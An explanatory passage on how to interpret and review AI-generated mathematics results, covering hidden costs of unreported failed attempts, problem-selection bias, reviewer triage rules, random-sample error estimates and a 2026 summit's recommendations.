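The cost per result depends on how many problems were tried. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten August results, but Willison (2026) noted in *1st August 2026* that the company didn't report how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving. If it tried 100 problems to get ten results, the cost was up to $20,000 per result. Similarly, if each of the 4,000 problems in the later evaluation used three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the total was 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each published family.

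Knowing the total number of attempts isn't enough to interpret a success rate, because the problems may differ greatly in difficulty. A model that solves 300 of 4,000 problems might have solved most of the easy ones and none of the hard ones. AGMAI therefore asks how many problems of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve and how the company chose them.

Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the problems were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these problems itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If a model can choose a problem after finding an argument that solves it, its success rate on such problems is weak evidence of how it would do on problems somebody else chose.

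A list of failures would also help mathematicians who want to work on the problems. They would learn which ones the model couldn't solve, and a partial argument might show where the difficulty lies.

### Deciding what to read first

The evidence from these releases supports several rules for reviewers:

- Check the statement and the literature before reading a long proof. In the Gemini study, 58 of the 63 correct answers either missed the point of the problem or were already known, so these checks would have removed 92% of them.
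- Give priority to results that other manuscripts use. One sign error brought down three manuscripts. If three arguments each have a 90% chance of being right, independently, a result that needs all of them has only a 73% chance.
- Use formalisation to decide what to check. For a complete Lean proof, experts can concentrate on the statement, the definitions and whether the result is new.
- Don't treat bad writing as proof of an error or good writing as a reason for trust.
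- Record the version, the parts checked and any remaining doubts, so that the next reviewer can start from there.

These rules help people find useful results, but they don't give an unbiased error rate, because experts would mostly read the manuscripts that interested them. Reviewing a random sample would give a better estimate. Suppose two specialists carefully reviewed each of 60 randomly chosen main results that lack a Lean proof, and found serious errors in six. The estimated error rate would be 10%, with a plausible range from about 5% to 20%. If the specialists missed some serious errors, these figures would be too low.

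Reviewers also need a reason to do this work. At a summit in October 2026, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry discussed how the profession should respond to AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends adjusting academic incentives to reflect the changing value of different kinds of scholarly work. It also recommends using formal proof to supplement existing practice, with experts guiding the formal libraries. The participants accept that the new practices may temporarily increase the burden on faculty.
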